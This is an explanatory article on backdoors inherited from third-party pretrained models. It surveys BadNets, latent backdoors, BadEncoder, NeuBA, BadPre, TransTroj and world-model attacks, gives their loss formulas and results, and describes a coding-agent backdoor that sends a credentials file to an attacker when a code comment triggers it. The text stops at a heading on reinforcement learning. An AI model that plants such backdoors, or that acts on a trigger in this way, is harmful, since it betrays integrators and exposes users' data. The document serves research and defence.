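# Backdoors inherited from third-party pretrained models

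## What is an inherited backdoor?

An inherited backdoor is hidden behaviour that an organisation unknowingly acquires when it adopts a machine-learning model that someone else trained. A *backdoor* is planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the *trigger*. Because the behaviour is already in the pretrained model, it can turn up in the finished product even if the organisation's own data is clean and its own training careful.

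Organisations start from other people's models because training one from scratch is expensive. A *pretrained model* is one that somebody has trained on broad data and released for others to adapt. The recipient downloads a *checkpoint*, which is a copy of the model's weights at one point in training. The weights are the numbers, from millions to about a trillion of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Nobody can spot a planted rule by reading the weights, although a programmer might spot a suspicious line of source code that way. The *supplier* is whoever provides the checkpoint, including a third party that alters someone else's model and republishes it. The *integrator* is the organisation that adapts the model and deploys it in its own system.

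### A traffic-sign classifier on a downloaded encoder

Suppose a company wants a car camera to recognise traffic signs. It has a few thousand labelled photographs, too few to train a good network from scratch, so it downloads an *encoder*. This is a model, or part of one, that turns an input into a *feature vector*, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that represents the input. A good encoder produces similar vectors for a stop sign in sunshine and in rain, and a clearly different vector for a speed-limit sign. The company adds a small classification head, which converts the feature vector into a score for each kind of sign. If *E* is the encoder and *h* the head, the classifier's output for a photograph *x* is *h*(*E*(*x*)). The head receives only *E*(*x*), so if a tampered encoder produces a speed-limit vector for a stop sign with a certain sticker on it, even an untampered head will output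 "speed limit".

The company then trains the combination on its own photographs, a step called *fine-tuning*. In full fine-tuning, every weight in the encoder and the head can change. Often the company instead freezes part of the network, usually the early layers that respond to general shapes, and trains only the rest. A third option, common with large language models, is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction beside them. For a layer whose weights form a grid *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers (nearly 16.8 million), LoRA replaces *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* has 4,096 rows and, for example, 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The company trains only 65,536 numbers for that layer, and the supplier's *W* stays in the product unchanged.

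In *distillation*, the company instead trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher, for instance because the camera's chip is too small to run the teacher. The company copies no weights, so a backdoor could reach the student only through the teacher's outputs.

Now let the supplier have planted the sticker backdoor. Three measurements describe the result:

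- *Clean accuracy* is accuracy on ordinary inputs that carry no trigger. The company would measure this anyway.
- *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. If 930 of 1,000 stickered stop signs come out as speed limits, it is 93%.
- *False trigger rate* is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the same behaviour appears. If 2 of 1,000 unmarked stop signs come out as speed limits, it is 0.2%.

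An attacker wants a high attack success rate, a false trigger rate near zero, and clean accuracy that matches an honest model's. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applies both rates to coding agents, which act instead of labelling, by replacing the wrong label with a harmful command. For images, an attack success rate means little unless someone also runs an honest model on the same pictures, because a sticker covers part of the sign and an honest classifier will get some stickered signs wrong too.

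### BadNets

The supply-chain concern comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which is also why traffic signs are the usual example. *BadNets* considers a user who either pays an outsider to train a network or downloads a trained one. In the first case, the user accepts the network if it reaches a target accuracy on private test data, so the attacker has to meet that target and still make the network get triggered inputs wrong.

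They began with outsourced training. They took 8,612 images of American signs in three groups (stop, speed limit and warning) and added copies with a small sticker on the sign and a false label. An honestly trained network had an average accuracy of 90.0% on clean images. Three backdoored networks, each with its own trigger, averaged between 87.1% and 90.2%, and classified 90% to 94% of triggered stop signs as speed limits. The researchers also put a sticky note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence. However, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% in the honestly trained network to 76.3% in the worst of the three backdoored ones. A buyer with an honestly trained network for comparison might have noticed the drop.

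The second experiment by Gu and colleagues is the one that concerns an integrator. Playing the unsuspecting user, they took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and adapted it to Swedish signs, using data with five classes. They froze the encoder layers and retrained the remaining three layers from scratch on clean Swedish images.

| Swedish classifier built on | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, triggered images |
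|---|---|---|
| Honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored American network | 74.9% | 61.6% |

The compromised classifier was slightly more accurate than the clean one on clean images, so a standard accuracy test would have favoured it. With the trigger present, it lost 13.3 points, against 2.5 for the clean classifier. (The 25% drop in the paper's abstract comes from a stronger version of the attack, in which the researchers amplified the neurons that respond to the trigger. That version also lost accuracy on clean images.) The attack is weak by later standards. It only had to lower accuracy, not produce a wrong answer the attacker chose, and freezing the encoder made it easier for the backdoor to survive retraining. It still showed that an integrator can train on only clean data and ship a model with someone else's backdoor.

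Gu and colleagues also examined how people obtained models at the time. The most popular source, the Caffe Model Zoo, listed 39. They found 22 entries with no hash, the short code that lets a user check that a downloaded file is the one the publisher posted. Another model's published hash did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on the model's page mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspected that the publisher had made an innocent update and forgotten to record it.

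### From supplier to deployed product

The equivalent source today is Hugging Face, a public platform that held about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026 (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*). A model goes through up to six steps between Hugging Face and a product.

| Step | Who controls it | What the integrator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Original developer | Whatever the developer discloses |
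| Release | Original developer and the hosting platform | The weights and any documentation |
| Republication (optional) | A third party that converts, compresses, merges or retrains the model | The new weights, and the parent model if the third party names it |
| Fine-tuning or distillation | Integrator | Its own data, its training, and the resulting change in the model |
| Validation | Integrator | Outputs on the inputs it chose to test |
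| Deployment | Integrator runs the system; users and outsiders supply the inputs | Inputs and outputs, if it records them |

Integrators increasingly download models whose training data is not openly available. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models with open training data fell from 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Without the data, an integrator cannot check what the supplier trained on, and even with the data it would have to trust that the supplier used nothing else.

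Republication is common and easy to overlook. Large models are awkward to run, so volunteers and small firms convert them to other file formats or store the weights at lower precision (quantization). Three groups that specialise in such repackaging accounted for over 22% of recent downloads in data from Longpre and colleagues. Each counts as a supplier here because the integrator receives the weights that the repackager posted.

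Chains can also grow long. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found 146 recorded descendants of a single IBM language model, spanning five generations. Many links go unrecorded. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that publishers don't have to name a parent model and that nobody verifies the ones they name, and they cite an earlier measurement that more than 60% of models on the platform document no parent. An integrator that picks up a fourth-generation model may therefore be unable to list everyone who trained or modified its weights. This is not evidence of tampering, but it means that trusting the original developer is not enough, because someone later in the chain could have added a backdoor.

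### What the attacker can and cannot do

The threat model assumes that the attacker can influence the model's weights only before the integrator downloads them, by choosing training data, training the model further, or editing the weights directly. The attacker may be the original developer, a republisher, or an intruder who replaces the file on a server. After the download, the attacker does not interfere with the integrator's data or training.

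Researchers make different assumptions about how much the attacker knows. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) assumes the attacker knows nothing about the later task. The integrator adds a classification head and fine-tunes every weight, and the attacker sees none of this. Zhan and colleagues assume the attacker knows what kind of work the model will do and what software will surround it, but not the training data. An attack that works with this knowledge may not work without it. However, a supplier who doesn't know the later task can still plant a *latent backdoor*, which becomes usable once a later task includes the class it targets.

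The attacker also has to get the trigger into the deployed system's input, which rarely requires breaking into the system. Anyone can put a sticker on a road sign, and a coding agent reads files written by strangers.

Two other attacks resemble an inherited backdoor but call for different defences. In the first, someone slips doctored examples into the data that the integrator itself collects. The deployed model may misbehave in the same way, but the integrator can search its own files for the evidence. With an inherited backdoor, those files are clean. The two attacks are easy to confuse because a supplier will often plant its backdoor by doctoring data too, as Gu and colleagues did, but that data belongs to the supplier and the integrator may never see it.

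The other is malicious code inside a model file. Some file formats can contain a program that runs when the user loads the model, and such files have turned up on public model hubs. This is ordinary malware, which a scanner can look for and which can be kept out by a format that stores only the weights and a description of their layout. An inherited backdoor is in the weights themselves, so it contains no code for a scanner to find and works just as well in the safer format.

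### A current example: Composer 2

Companies with widely used products build on other developers' checkpoints, just as small firms and hobbyists do. In March 2026, Cursor, the company behind a popular AI coding tool, released a model called Composer 2. (The tool has since become Grok Build, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).) Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) states that the company started from Kimi K2.5, an openly released model with 1.04 trillion weights from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI.

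Cursor compared three open models before choosing one. It tested how well they knew programming, kept track of a file through many edits, and predicted the company's own code. Kimi led on the first test and DeepSeek V3.2 on the other two. Cursor also considered how efficiently Kimi ran on its infrastructure. These criteria all measure ability or efficiency, and a backdoored model could do well on every one.

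Cursor adapted Kimi K2.5 much more heavily than the traffic-sign company adapted its model. It continued pretraining on a large body of data, mostly code, then fine-tuned briefly on coding tasks, then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high score. The reinforcement learning updated all the weights. Cursor also used a little distillation, training some extra layers, added to speed up output, to reproduce the main model's predictions. On Cursor's internal benchmark, the score rose from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2.

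Cursor did not name Composer 2's base model at launch, but confirmed it after users noticed references to Kimi and asked, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). A Cursor executive added that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base. That fraction does not measure how much of the base model's behaviour remains. The next version, Composer 2.5, starts from the same checkpoint, though Cursor says in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it is now training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI.

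Zhan and colleagues cite Composer 2 as an example of a model built on third-party pretrained weights, and they allege no backdoor in it or in Kimi K2.5. The case matters because even a company with the means to retrain a trillion-weight model started from another party's weights.

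## How can a supplier target a task it never sees?

The American traffic-sign network that Gu and colleagues backdoored made a Swedish classifier built from it less accurate, but it did not let them choose which wrong label the classifier gave. An ordinary backdoor links the trigger to a label such as "speed limit" through the network's output layer, where each label has its own weights. The integrator breaks that link by replacing the layer with a new one trained for its own labels, which the supplier may never know.

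A supplier can target a task it never sees by linking the trigger to features instead of a label. It picks a class that integrators are likely to use, finds the feature vector the encoder produces for real members of that class, and alters the encoder until any input carrying the trigger produces nearly the same vector. When an integrator later trains a new output layer to recognise the class, using its own clean data, the layer learns to give the class's label to vectors in that region, so it also gives that label to triggered inputs.

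### Latent backdoors

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, built the latent backdoor on this principle. Their running example is face recognition. A supplier publishes a network that recognises celebrities. The person it wants to target is not a celebrity, but may one day be in the staff-recognition system of a company that adapts the network. The supplier collects some photographs of that person and adds them to the network as a temporary extra class. It computes a trigger pattern that already pushes the network's internal values towards those of the target, and then adjusts the weights to minimise

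*J* = ℓ(*y*, *F*(*x*)) + λ · *D*(*G*(*x* + trigger), φ)

*F*(*x*) is the network's prediction for a photograph *x*, *y* is the correct label, and ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction. This first term keeps the network accurate at its advertised task. In the second term, *G* gives the output of a chosen internal layer, *K*, and φ is that layer's typical output for real photographs of the target (in practice, the average). *D* measures the distance between *G*'s output and φ, and λ sets how much that distance counts. The second term becomes small only when a stranger's photograph with the trigger on it looks, from layer *K* onwards, like a photograph of the target.

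The supplier then removes the temporary class by restoring the original celebrity output layer. This doesn't weaken the backdoor, which is in the first *K* layers. The released model has no output for the target person, so no input can produce that label, and a scan that examines the model's labels one by one will not find it.

The backdoor usually survives the integrator's training if the integrator freezes at least the first *K* layers. Those layers then compute exactly what they computed before release, so a triggered photograph and a real photograph of the target still produce nearly the same list of numbers at layer *K*. The later layers receive only that list, and however they are trained, they will usually give two nearly identical lists the same label. A classifier that reliably recognises the target will therefore usually classify triggered photographs of strangers as the target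 too. Yao and colleagues state this as a lemma that holds with high probability, not certainty, because a classifier could in principle draw a boundary between two lists that are close but not equal.

The argument depends on the integrator freezing layers. Yao and colleagues assumed that the supplier would recommend which layers to freeze and that the integrator would follow the advice. This was plausible when Google's and Facebook's tutorials suggested retraining only the last layer. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a later attack paper, treats full fine-tuning as the more realistic case.

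Yao and colleagues tested four pairs of tasks.

| Supplier's task | Integrator's task | Target images used | Attack success rate | With a single target image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 45 | 96.6% | 46.6% |
| German traffic signs | American traffic signs | 50 | 100% | 70.1% |
| Celebrity faces | Faces of 65 other people | 45 | 100% | 92.4% |
| Celebrity faces | Irises of 520 people | 3 | 100% | 78.6% |

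The iris test shows that the supplier still had to know something about the target task. Faces and irises have little in common, so Yao and colleagues first retrained the face network on irises from 480 other people, which a supplier who expected only face recognition would not have done. The supplier also had to compute the trigger rather than use a random pattern, since random patterns succeeded less than 20% of the time on traffic signs. In the 16-layer face network, the backdoor worked at layer 14, but success fell sharply at earlier layers. Yao and colleagues attributed this to the much larger number of values those layers produce, and thought an attacker with more data and computing power might do better.

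In the table, the attacker's pictures of the target came from the same collection as the integrator's training data, which makes the attack look more effective. Yao and colleagues therefore repeated the attack with pictures gathered separately. It still succeeded 100% of the time with smartphone photographs of stop signs on American streets, and 90.8% of the time with five iris images cropped from headshots found online.

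They also tried targeting several politicians at once, since one of them might later hold high office and be added to a security system. The attack's success rate stayed close to 100% with up to three targets and fell to about 60% with nine. So a supplier can plant backdoors for people who are not yet worth impersonating.

### BadEncoder

Yao and colleagues' method needs labelled images from a task close to the integrator's. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) removed most of that requirement. It attacks encoders made by self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on unlabelled images, for example by learning to give similar vectors to two different crops of the same photograph. Such an encoder has no classes, so there is no output layer to restore afterwards.

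The supplier starts with an honest encoder *f* and produces an altered one, *f*′. It needs a pile of unlabelled images *x*, a trigger *e*, and at least one picture *r* of the target class, called the reference image, which it can take from the internet. The method compares vectors by cosine similarity, written *s*, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The supplier minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

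- *L*₀ = −average of *s*(*f*′(*x* with *e*), *f*′(*r*)). This falls as triggered images come to resemble the reference image.
- *L*₁ = −*s*(*f*′(*r*), *f*(*r*)). This keeps the reference image where the honest encoder put it, so that a classifier will still recognise it as a member of its class.
- *L*₂ = −average of *s*(*f*′(*x*), *f*(*x*)). This keeps ordinary images where they were.

Jia and colleagues call the first two terms together the effectiveness loss and the third the utility loss, but the attack's success also depends on the utility loss. With all three terms, the attack succeeded 99.73% of the time on a ten-class task. Without *L*₁, the success rate fell to 59.15%. Without *L*₂, which was meant only to preserve accuracy, it fell to 9.09%, because the damaged encoder led the classifier to mislabel the reference image as well.

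### A worked example with two numbers

As a simplified example, suppose a clean encoder produces feature vectors with two entries, near (4, 1) for stop signs and near (1, 4) for speed-limit signs. An integrator trains a linear classifier on these vectors, and it learns to subtract the second number from the first and answer "stop" if the result is positive and "speed limit" if it is negative. A stop sign scores 4 − 1 = 3 and a speed-limit sign scores 1 − 4 = −3, so the classifier labels both correctly.

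If the stop sign has a sticker on it, the unaltered encoder's output barely changes, to (3.9, 1.1), say, which scores 2.8 and is still classified as "stop". A supplier who has used a speed-limit sign at (1, 4) as the reference image alters the encoder so that the stickered sign gives (1.2, 3.9). This raises the output's cosine similarity to the reference from about 0.50 to almost 1, which *L*₀ rewards. The score is now −2.7, and the classifier outputs "speed limit".

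The integrator did nothing wrong. Its training pictures had no stickers, so the altered encoder gave them the same vectors as the unaltered one, and the integrator learned the same rule it would have learned with the unaltered encoder.

A different integrator might want to separate speed-limit signs from warning signs, which the encoder puts near (−3, 2). Its classifier could use the rule "speed limit if the first number is above −1". The encoder also maps a stickered warning sign to (1.2, 3.9), so this classifier labels it "speed limit" too. The supplier only needed both tasks to include speed limits, and did not have to know either classifier's rule.

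The example also shows how the attack can fail. If the supplier had picked an unusual speed-limit photograph that the encoder places at (3, 2), the first classifier would score it +1 and label it, along with every triggered image, a stop sign. Jia and colleagues observed this kind of failure with pictures of trucks. One reference photograph gave a success rate of 99.73%, while two others, which the finished classifier mislabelled, gave 11.64% and 0.23%. Using all three together gave 99.24%, so an attacker who can't check the integrator's classifier can use several reference photographs.

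### How far one backdoored encoder reaches

Jia and colleagues trained an encoder on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles with no traffic signs in it. They planted a backdoor in the encoder, then built a classifier for 43 kinds of German traffic sign on top. The trigger made the classifier label 98.64% of test images "priority sign", compared with 2.79% when the classifier was built on a clean encoder. The rate was still 93.27% when the unlabelled images used to plant the backdoor were photographs of food, so those images did not have to resemble the encoder's training data.

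One encoder can carry several backdoors. Jia and colleagues gave a single encoder three triggers, each for a different task, and the attack success rate was 93.35% on traffic signs and 100% on both house numbers and everyday objects.

They also altered two encoders that large companies had released: one from Google, and the image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pictures with accompanying text. Attack success rates were between 98.9% and 99.99% with the Google encoder, and between 99.3% and 99.99% for classifiers trained on the altered CLIP encoder.

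An integrator can also use CLIP to classify pictures without any training, by comparing a picture's vector with the vectors of sentences such as "a photo of a truck". The backdoor's reported success rates in this setting were 99.8% to 100%. The 100%, on house numbers, is weaker evidence than it appears, because clean CLIP identified only about 12% of the digits correctly, barely better than guessing, and already put more than half of the triggered images in the target class. The test on everyday objects is more convincing. Clean CLIP was right 94.6% of the time and gave the target label to 10% of triggered images, while the backdoored model gave it to 99.96%.

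### Giving up the choice of class

Both attacks described so far require the supplier to name a class in advance. Some researchers have designed attacks without this requirement, but these give the supplier less control.

*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) introduced NeuBA, a method that ties each trigger to an arbitrary vector chosen by the supplier. During pretraining, the network learns its normal task and also learns to output that vector whenever the trigger is present, regardless of the rest of the input. The supplier needs no images or text from any later task. The paper tested NeuBA on two image networks and on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that were then standard starting points for text classifiers.

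The integrator's classifier will assign a made-up vector to some class, but the supplier cannot know which one. In the two-number example, suppose the trigger produces (−5, −5). One training run might produce the rule "stop if first minus second plus 0.3 is positive", and another, with a different random start, might produce the same rule with minus 0.3. Both rules label real signs correctly, but the first classifies the triggered sign as "stop" and the second as "speed limit".

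Zhang and colleagues found that the label a trigger produced changed with the random seed of the fine-tuning. To compensate, they planted six triggers with vectors far apart, so that at least one was likely to land in each class. On six tasks, including spam detection and telling cats from dogs, the success rate for each label was between 91.9% and 100%. Those are the best figures from five fine-tuning runs, and every task had only two classes. An attacker would also have to query the deployed system to learn which trigger produces which label. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to apply when there are more classes than triggers.

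The attacker in *BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) tries to make the model answer badly, without choosing what the answer will be. BERT learns language by filling in missing words. Chen and colleagues continued its training on text in which some sentences contained a rare trigger word, and for those sentences they replaced the correct answers with random words. The model learned to produce poor representations of any sentence containing the trigger, so whatever an integrator built on it would probably answer badly on those sentences too.

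Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored model for ten language tasks. When the trigger was present, accuracy at judging whether a film review is positive or negative fell from 92.2% to 51.3%, close to chance. The score for finding names of people and places in text fell from 88.0 to 40.9. Question answering was less affected, losing between 19% and 29% of its score. The choice of random words mattered. When Chen and colleagues used antonyms instead, the backdoor hardly affected the later tasks. They suspect that because opposites appear in the same contexts ("the film was good", "the film was bad"), learning to swap them barely changes how the model represents a sentence.

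The newest attack of this kind is on speech. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, argue that a supplier of a general-purpose audio model cannot realistically pick a target label, because one integrator may transcribe speech while another verifies a speaker's identity, and these tasks share no labels. They used ordinary sounds as triggers, such as a siren or a barking dog, and trained the model to output the same uninformative vector whenever a trigger was present. A single backdoored model performed much worse on all nine downstream tasks when the trigger played.

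For speech transcription, the word error rate rose from about 11% to 99.9%. When one loudspeaker played the speech and another played the siren, the rate was 83%, compared with 25% in the same room for a system built on the clean model. The attacker can't choose what the transcript says, but can make transcription fail using only a loudspeaker.

### Choosing a class without knowing the task

Papers in this area often call an attack "task-agnostic". *Patronus* (2025), for instance, uses the term for a language-model backdoor that survives fine-tuning and works across arbitrary later tasks. The term covers two situations. In NeuBA and *BadPre*, the supplier chooses neither the task nor the class. In TransTroj, a supply-chain poisoning attack by Wang and colleagues, the supplier chooses a class but not a task, so the backdoor produces the chosen answer only if the integrator's task includes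 that class.

TransTroj addresses a weakness in the earlier attacks. Their triggers never occur in the integrator's data, so fine-tuning doesn't reinforce them and can erase the network's response to them. Wang and colleagues first use ten pictures of the target class from the internet to compute a trigger that makes a clean encoder represent triggered images somewhat like that class. They then alter the encoder to make the representations nearly identical. Fine-tuning on the integrator's own pictures of the class is then meant to help preserve the backdoor.

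Wang and colleagues tested three image encoders on six tasks and let fine-tuning change every weight. TransTroj succeeded on 91.5% to 100% of triggered images. BadEncoder, which had seemed almost perfect when its encoder was frozen, had a success rate below 10% in 13 of the 18 combinations. NeuBA, which they extended to tasks with many classes, ranged from 3% to 82%. A single TransTroj backdoor aimed at sunflowers succeeded at least 98.7% of the time on each of three image collections that contain sunflowers.

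So the figures from 2019 and 2021 hold for integrators who leave most of the network unchanged, and the newer method extends the threat to those who do not. The TransTroj trigger is a faint change to every pixel of the image instead of a patch in one corner. The change is hard to notice, but an attacker would generally have to edit the image file to apply it and could not use a sticker on a road sign.

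### From labelling pictures to finding objects

All the image attacks above target classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. A car or a warehouse robot more often needs object detection, which draws a box around each object and names it, or segmentation, which marks each object's exact pixels. Backdoors made for classification transfer poorly to these tasks. In *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) planted seven earlier kinds of backdoor in image classifiers, then built object detectors on the same networks. Nearly all the backdoors worked more than 95% of the time in the classifiers, but none worked more than 7% of the time in the detectors when tested on COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes.

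Liu and colleagues give two reasons why a backdoor planted in a classifier may fail when the network is reused in a detector. First, a detector relies on somewhat different features from a classifier, so the new output stage may not use the features the backdoor depends on. Second, earlier attacks train on pictures of a trigger pasted over an ordinary scene, so the network learns to associate the target class with the combination of trigger and background. A detector classifies small regions, where the trigger has to activate the backdoor without the rest of the scene.

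The attack aims to make a detector report an object that isn't there. It gives the trigger the texture of the target class (for example, a patch with the colouring of a banana), because many visual tasks use texture. The poisoned training pictures show the trigger on a blank background. When the pretrained network was frozen, detectors drew a false box of the target class around the trigger in 86.6% to 99.0% of cases, and segmentation models did the same in 88.9% to 99.6%.

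These figures are for networks pretrained with labels. On networks pretrained without labels, the kind BadEncoder attacks, the method did much worse, reaching 37.6% on detection, while BadEncoder reached 0.4%. In these experiments, a backdoor transferred reliably from one type of task to another only when the supplier had designed it to do so.

### World models: backdooring a controller the supplier never touches

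A *world model* is a learned simulator that turns an observation, such as a camera image, into an internal state and predicts how each possible action would change that state. A separate controller uses those predictions to choose an action. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) considers an integrator who downloads a world model and supplies their own controller, goals and clean data.

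Here the supplier has to change what the world model predicts, as well as send triggered images to a chosen internal state. In a classifier, a given feature vector leads more or less directly to a label, but a controller compares possible actions and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. Riaño and colleagues choose an ordinary internal state as an anchor and alter the predictions around it. From the anchor, the altered model predicts that the attacker's chosen action will keep things stable and that every other action will lead to a bad state that can't be escaped. The integrator then trains a controller inside this world model, and the controller correctly learns that the attacker's action is the only good one in the anchor state. In deployment, the trigger makes the world model output the anchor state, and the controller takes that action.

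On a simulated two-legged walker, a controller trained on the backdoored world model scored 961 on clean input, about the same as one trained on a clean model (958). With a coloured patch in the camera image, its score fell to 42 and all six joints followed the attacker's chosen action. The patch had no effect on the controller trained on a clean model. When Riaño and colleagues left out the part that maps triggered images to the anchor, the trigger had almost no effect. On a four-legged robot, the attack controlled only 8 of 12 joints, and the controller scored 519 on clean input, compared with 697 for one trained on a clean model.

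Some controllers search through possible plans at every step instead of training in advance, and Riaño and colleagues had to build a second version of the attack for these. The supplier therefore needs to know what type of controller the integrator will use, though not its goal. When they tested the second version on a simulated arm that reaches for a target, the trigger cut the success rate from 78% to about 11%. All the experiments took place in simulation, with models small enough to train in a research laboratory. The concern is the much larger world models now in development, which few users will be able to train themselves.

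Riaño and colleagues also tested what happens when the supplier guesses the goal wrong. They planted a backdoor meant for walking, and the integrator trained the same simulated body to run. The trigger still made it fail, cutting its score from 445 to 40. But only four of the six joints followed the attacker's chosen action, and the other two moved in the opposite direction.

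## Why does ordinary fine-tuning often fail to remove a backdoor?

Ordinary fine-tuning often fails to remove a backdoor because clean data contains no triggered inputs, and training corrects only the mistakes a model makes on the data it receives. If a traffic-sign classifier already gets every unmarked stop sign right, fine-tuning on those signs does not correct how it classifies signs with the trigger sticker. Fine-tuning does change the weights that produce the backdoor, which sometimes weakens or removes it, but only as a side effect of changes made for other reasons.

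Fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor from a language model when the trigger is a rare word. The model stores a separate vector for each word or word fragment. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) points out that fine-tuning will hardly change the trigger's vector, because the word hardly ever occurs in the integrator's data. Fine-tuning can still weaken the backdoor by changing the rest of the network, which processes both triggered and ordinary sentences.

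### What one training step does to a backdoor

Training measures a model's errors with a number called the loss. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A fine-tuning step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss on clean data:

θ′ = θ − η · *g*(clean)

Here θ is the list of weights before the step, θ′ is the list after it, *g*(clean) is the gradient on the integrator's data, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

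Now take a second loss, the backdoor loss, which is low when triggered inputs produce the planted response. If the model gives that response with probability *p*, the backdoor loss is −log *p*. The integrator can't compute it without knowing the trigger, but it has a gradient all the same, *g*(backdoor). Changing one weight by a small amount changes the backdoor loss by roughly that amount times the weight's entry in *g*(backdoor). The fine-tuning step changes each weight by −η times its entry in *g*(clean). Adding up the effects over all the weights gives

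change in backdoor loss ≈ −η · [*g*(backdoor) · *g*(clean)]

The expression in brackets is an inner product, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Kurita and colleagues published this formula in 2020. Zhan and colleagues used it six years later to study coding agents.

Suppose a model has only two weights, *g*(backdoor) is (1, 2), the learning rate is 0.1, and the backdoor loss is 0.50, so the planted response has a probability of 61%. The effect of one step depends on the clean gradient:

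| Clean gradient | Inner product | Backdoor loss after the step | Probability of planted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.30 | 74% |
| (2, −1) | 0 | 0.50 | 61% |
| (1, −2) | −3 | 0.80 | 45% |

In the first row, clean training strengthens the backdoor, even though no trigger appears in the data. It has no effect in the second row and weakens the backdoor only in the third. In all three cases, the integrator would see the loss on its own data fall.

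The formula approximates the effect of one small step. Fine-tuning takes thousands of steps, and both gradients change along the way, so a calculation made at release does not predict how the full run will affect the backdoor.

### Strength and compatibility

Zhan and colleagues identify two properties of the released model that should help a backdoor survive. The first is the backdoor's strength, meaning how low the backdoor loss is before the integrator starts training. The second is gradient compatibility, the inner product divided by the length of *g*(backdoor), which is positive if clean training initially reinforces the backdoor and negative if it initially erodes the backdoor.

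A backdoor's strength matters because the backdoor loss can rise somewhat before the model's output changes. A classifier with two labels outputs the planted label as long as that label's probability is above 50%, or equivalently, as long as the backdoor loss is below 0.69. If every fine-tuning step adds 0.01 to the loss, a backdoor that starts at 0.50 fails after 20 steps, and one that starts at 0.02 fails after 68. Both would have had an attack success rate of 100% at release, so that rate is of little use for predicting how long a backdoor will last.

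To test the effects of backdoor strength and compatibility, Zhan and colleagues made many variants of one backdoored model and fine-tuned them identically. When compatibility was roughly constant, the weakest variants kept an attack success rate of 23% and the strongest up to 95%. When strength was roughly constant, the success rate generally rose with compatibility, though not at every point. The experiment supports the explanation but does not establish how much each factor contributes, because the researchers could not vary one without slightly changing the other.

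A positive compatibility at release does not guarantee that a backdoor will survive fine-tuning. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) planted two backdoors in a small language model that classified film reviews, then fine-tuned it on clean reviews. They measured how closely the clean and backdoor gradients aligned, on a scale from −1 to 1. The backdoor with a similarity of 0.60 kept its 100% success rate, while the success rate of the one with a similarity of 0.20 fell to 70%. This does not refute the formula, because Cui and colleagues took the gradients with respect to the outputs of the model's last layer, not its weights, and both gradients could change during training.

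### Three coding agents

In their main experiment, Zhan and colleagues tracked a backdoor through the two kinds of training that developers commonly use to turn a language model into an agent. They used three Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. A comment in the code triggered the backdoor, which made the agent run a command that sent a credentials file to an attacker. Acting as the integrator, they then fine-tuned each model for 3,000 updates on 5,000 records of an agent solving software problems. Next, they applied 150 steps of reinforcement learning on other programming tasks, giving full reward for a working fix and partial reward for one that resembled the correct answer. The supplier's data and the integrator's had no tasks in common.

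They also tested a version prepared for persistence, in which the supplier trained the backdoored model further before release to raise both its strength and its compatibility with the kind of training it expected. The ordinary backdoor had an attack success rate of 100% at release in every model. These are the rates afterwards:

| Model size | Backdoor | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
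|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion | Prepared | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion | Prepared | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion | Prepared | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning did most of the work of removal, and for the ordinary backdoor it removed a lot. What remained could still be useful to an attacker who can place the trigger in many files and needs to steal the credentials only once. At 7% per attempt, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about half the time, and at 20% nearly nine times in ten. (Real attempts on similar files may not be independent.)

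Strength and compatibility do not explain the differences between models. The prepared 30-billion-parameter model scored higher on both than the prepared 7-billion-parameter one, yet its backdoor survived half as well. The measurements seem more useful for comparing versions of one model than different models.

The experiment is also less realistic for the largest model, which has 30 billion parameters, because planting the ordinary backdoor cut the number of benchmark tasks it solved from 101 to 20 out of 300. An integrator who compared the tampered checkpoint with the original would have had good reason to reject it. By the end of training, the prepared agents solved at least as many tasks as those with the ordinary backdoor at all three model sizes.

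### Reinforcement learning

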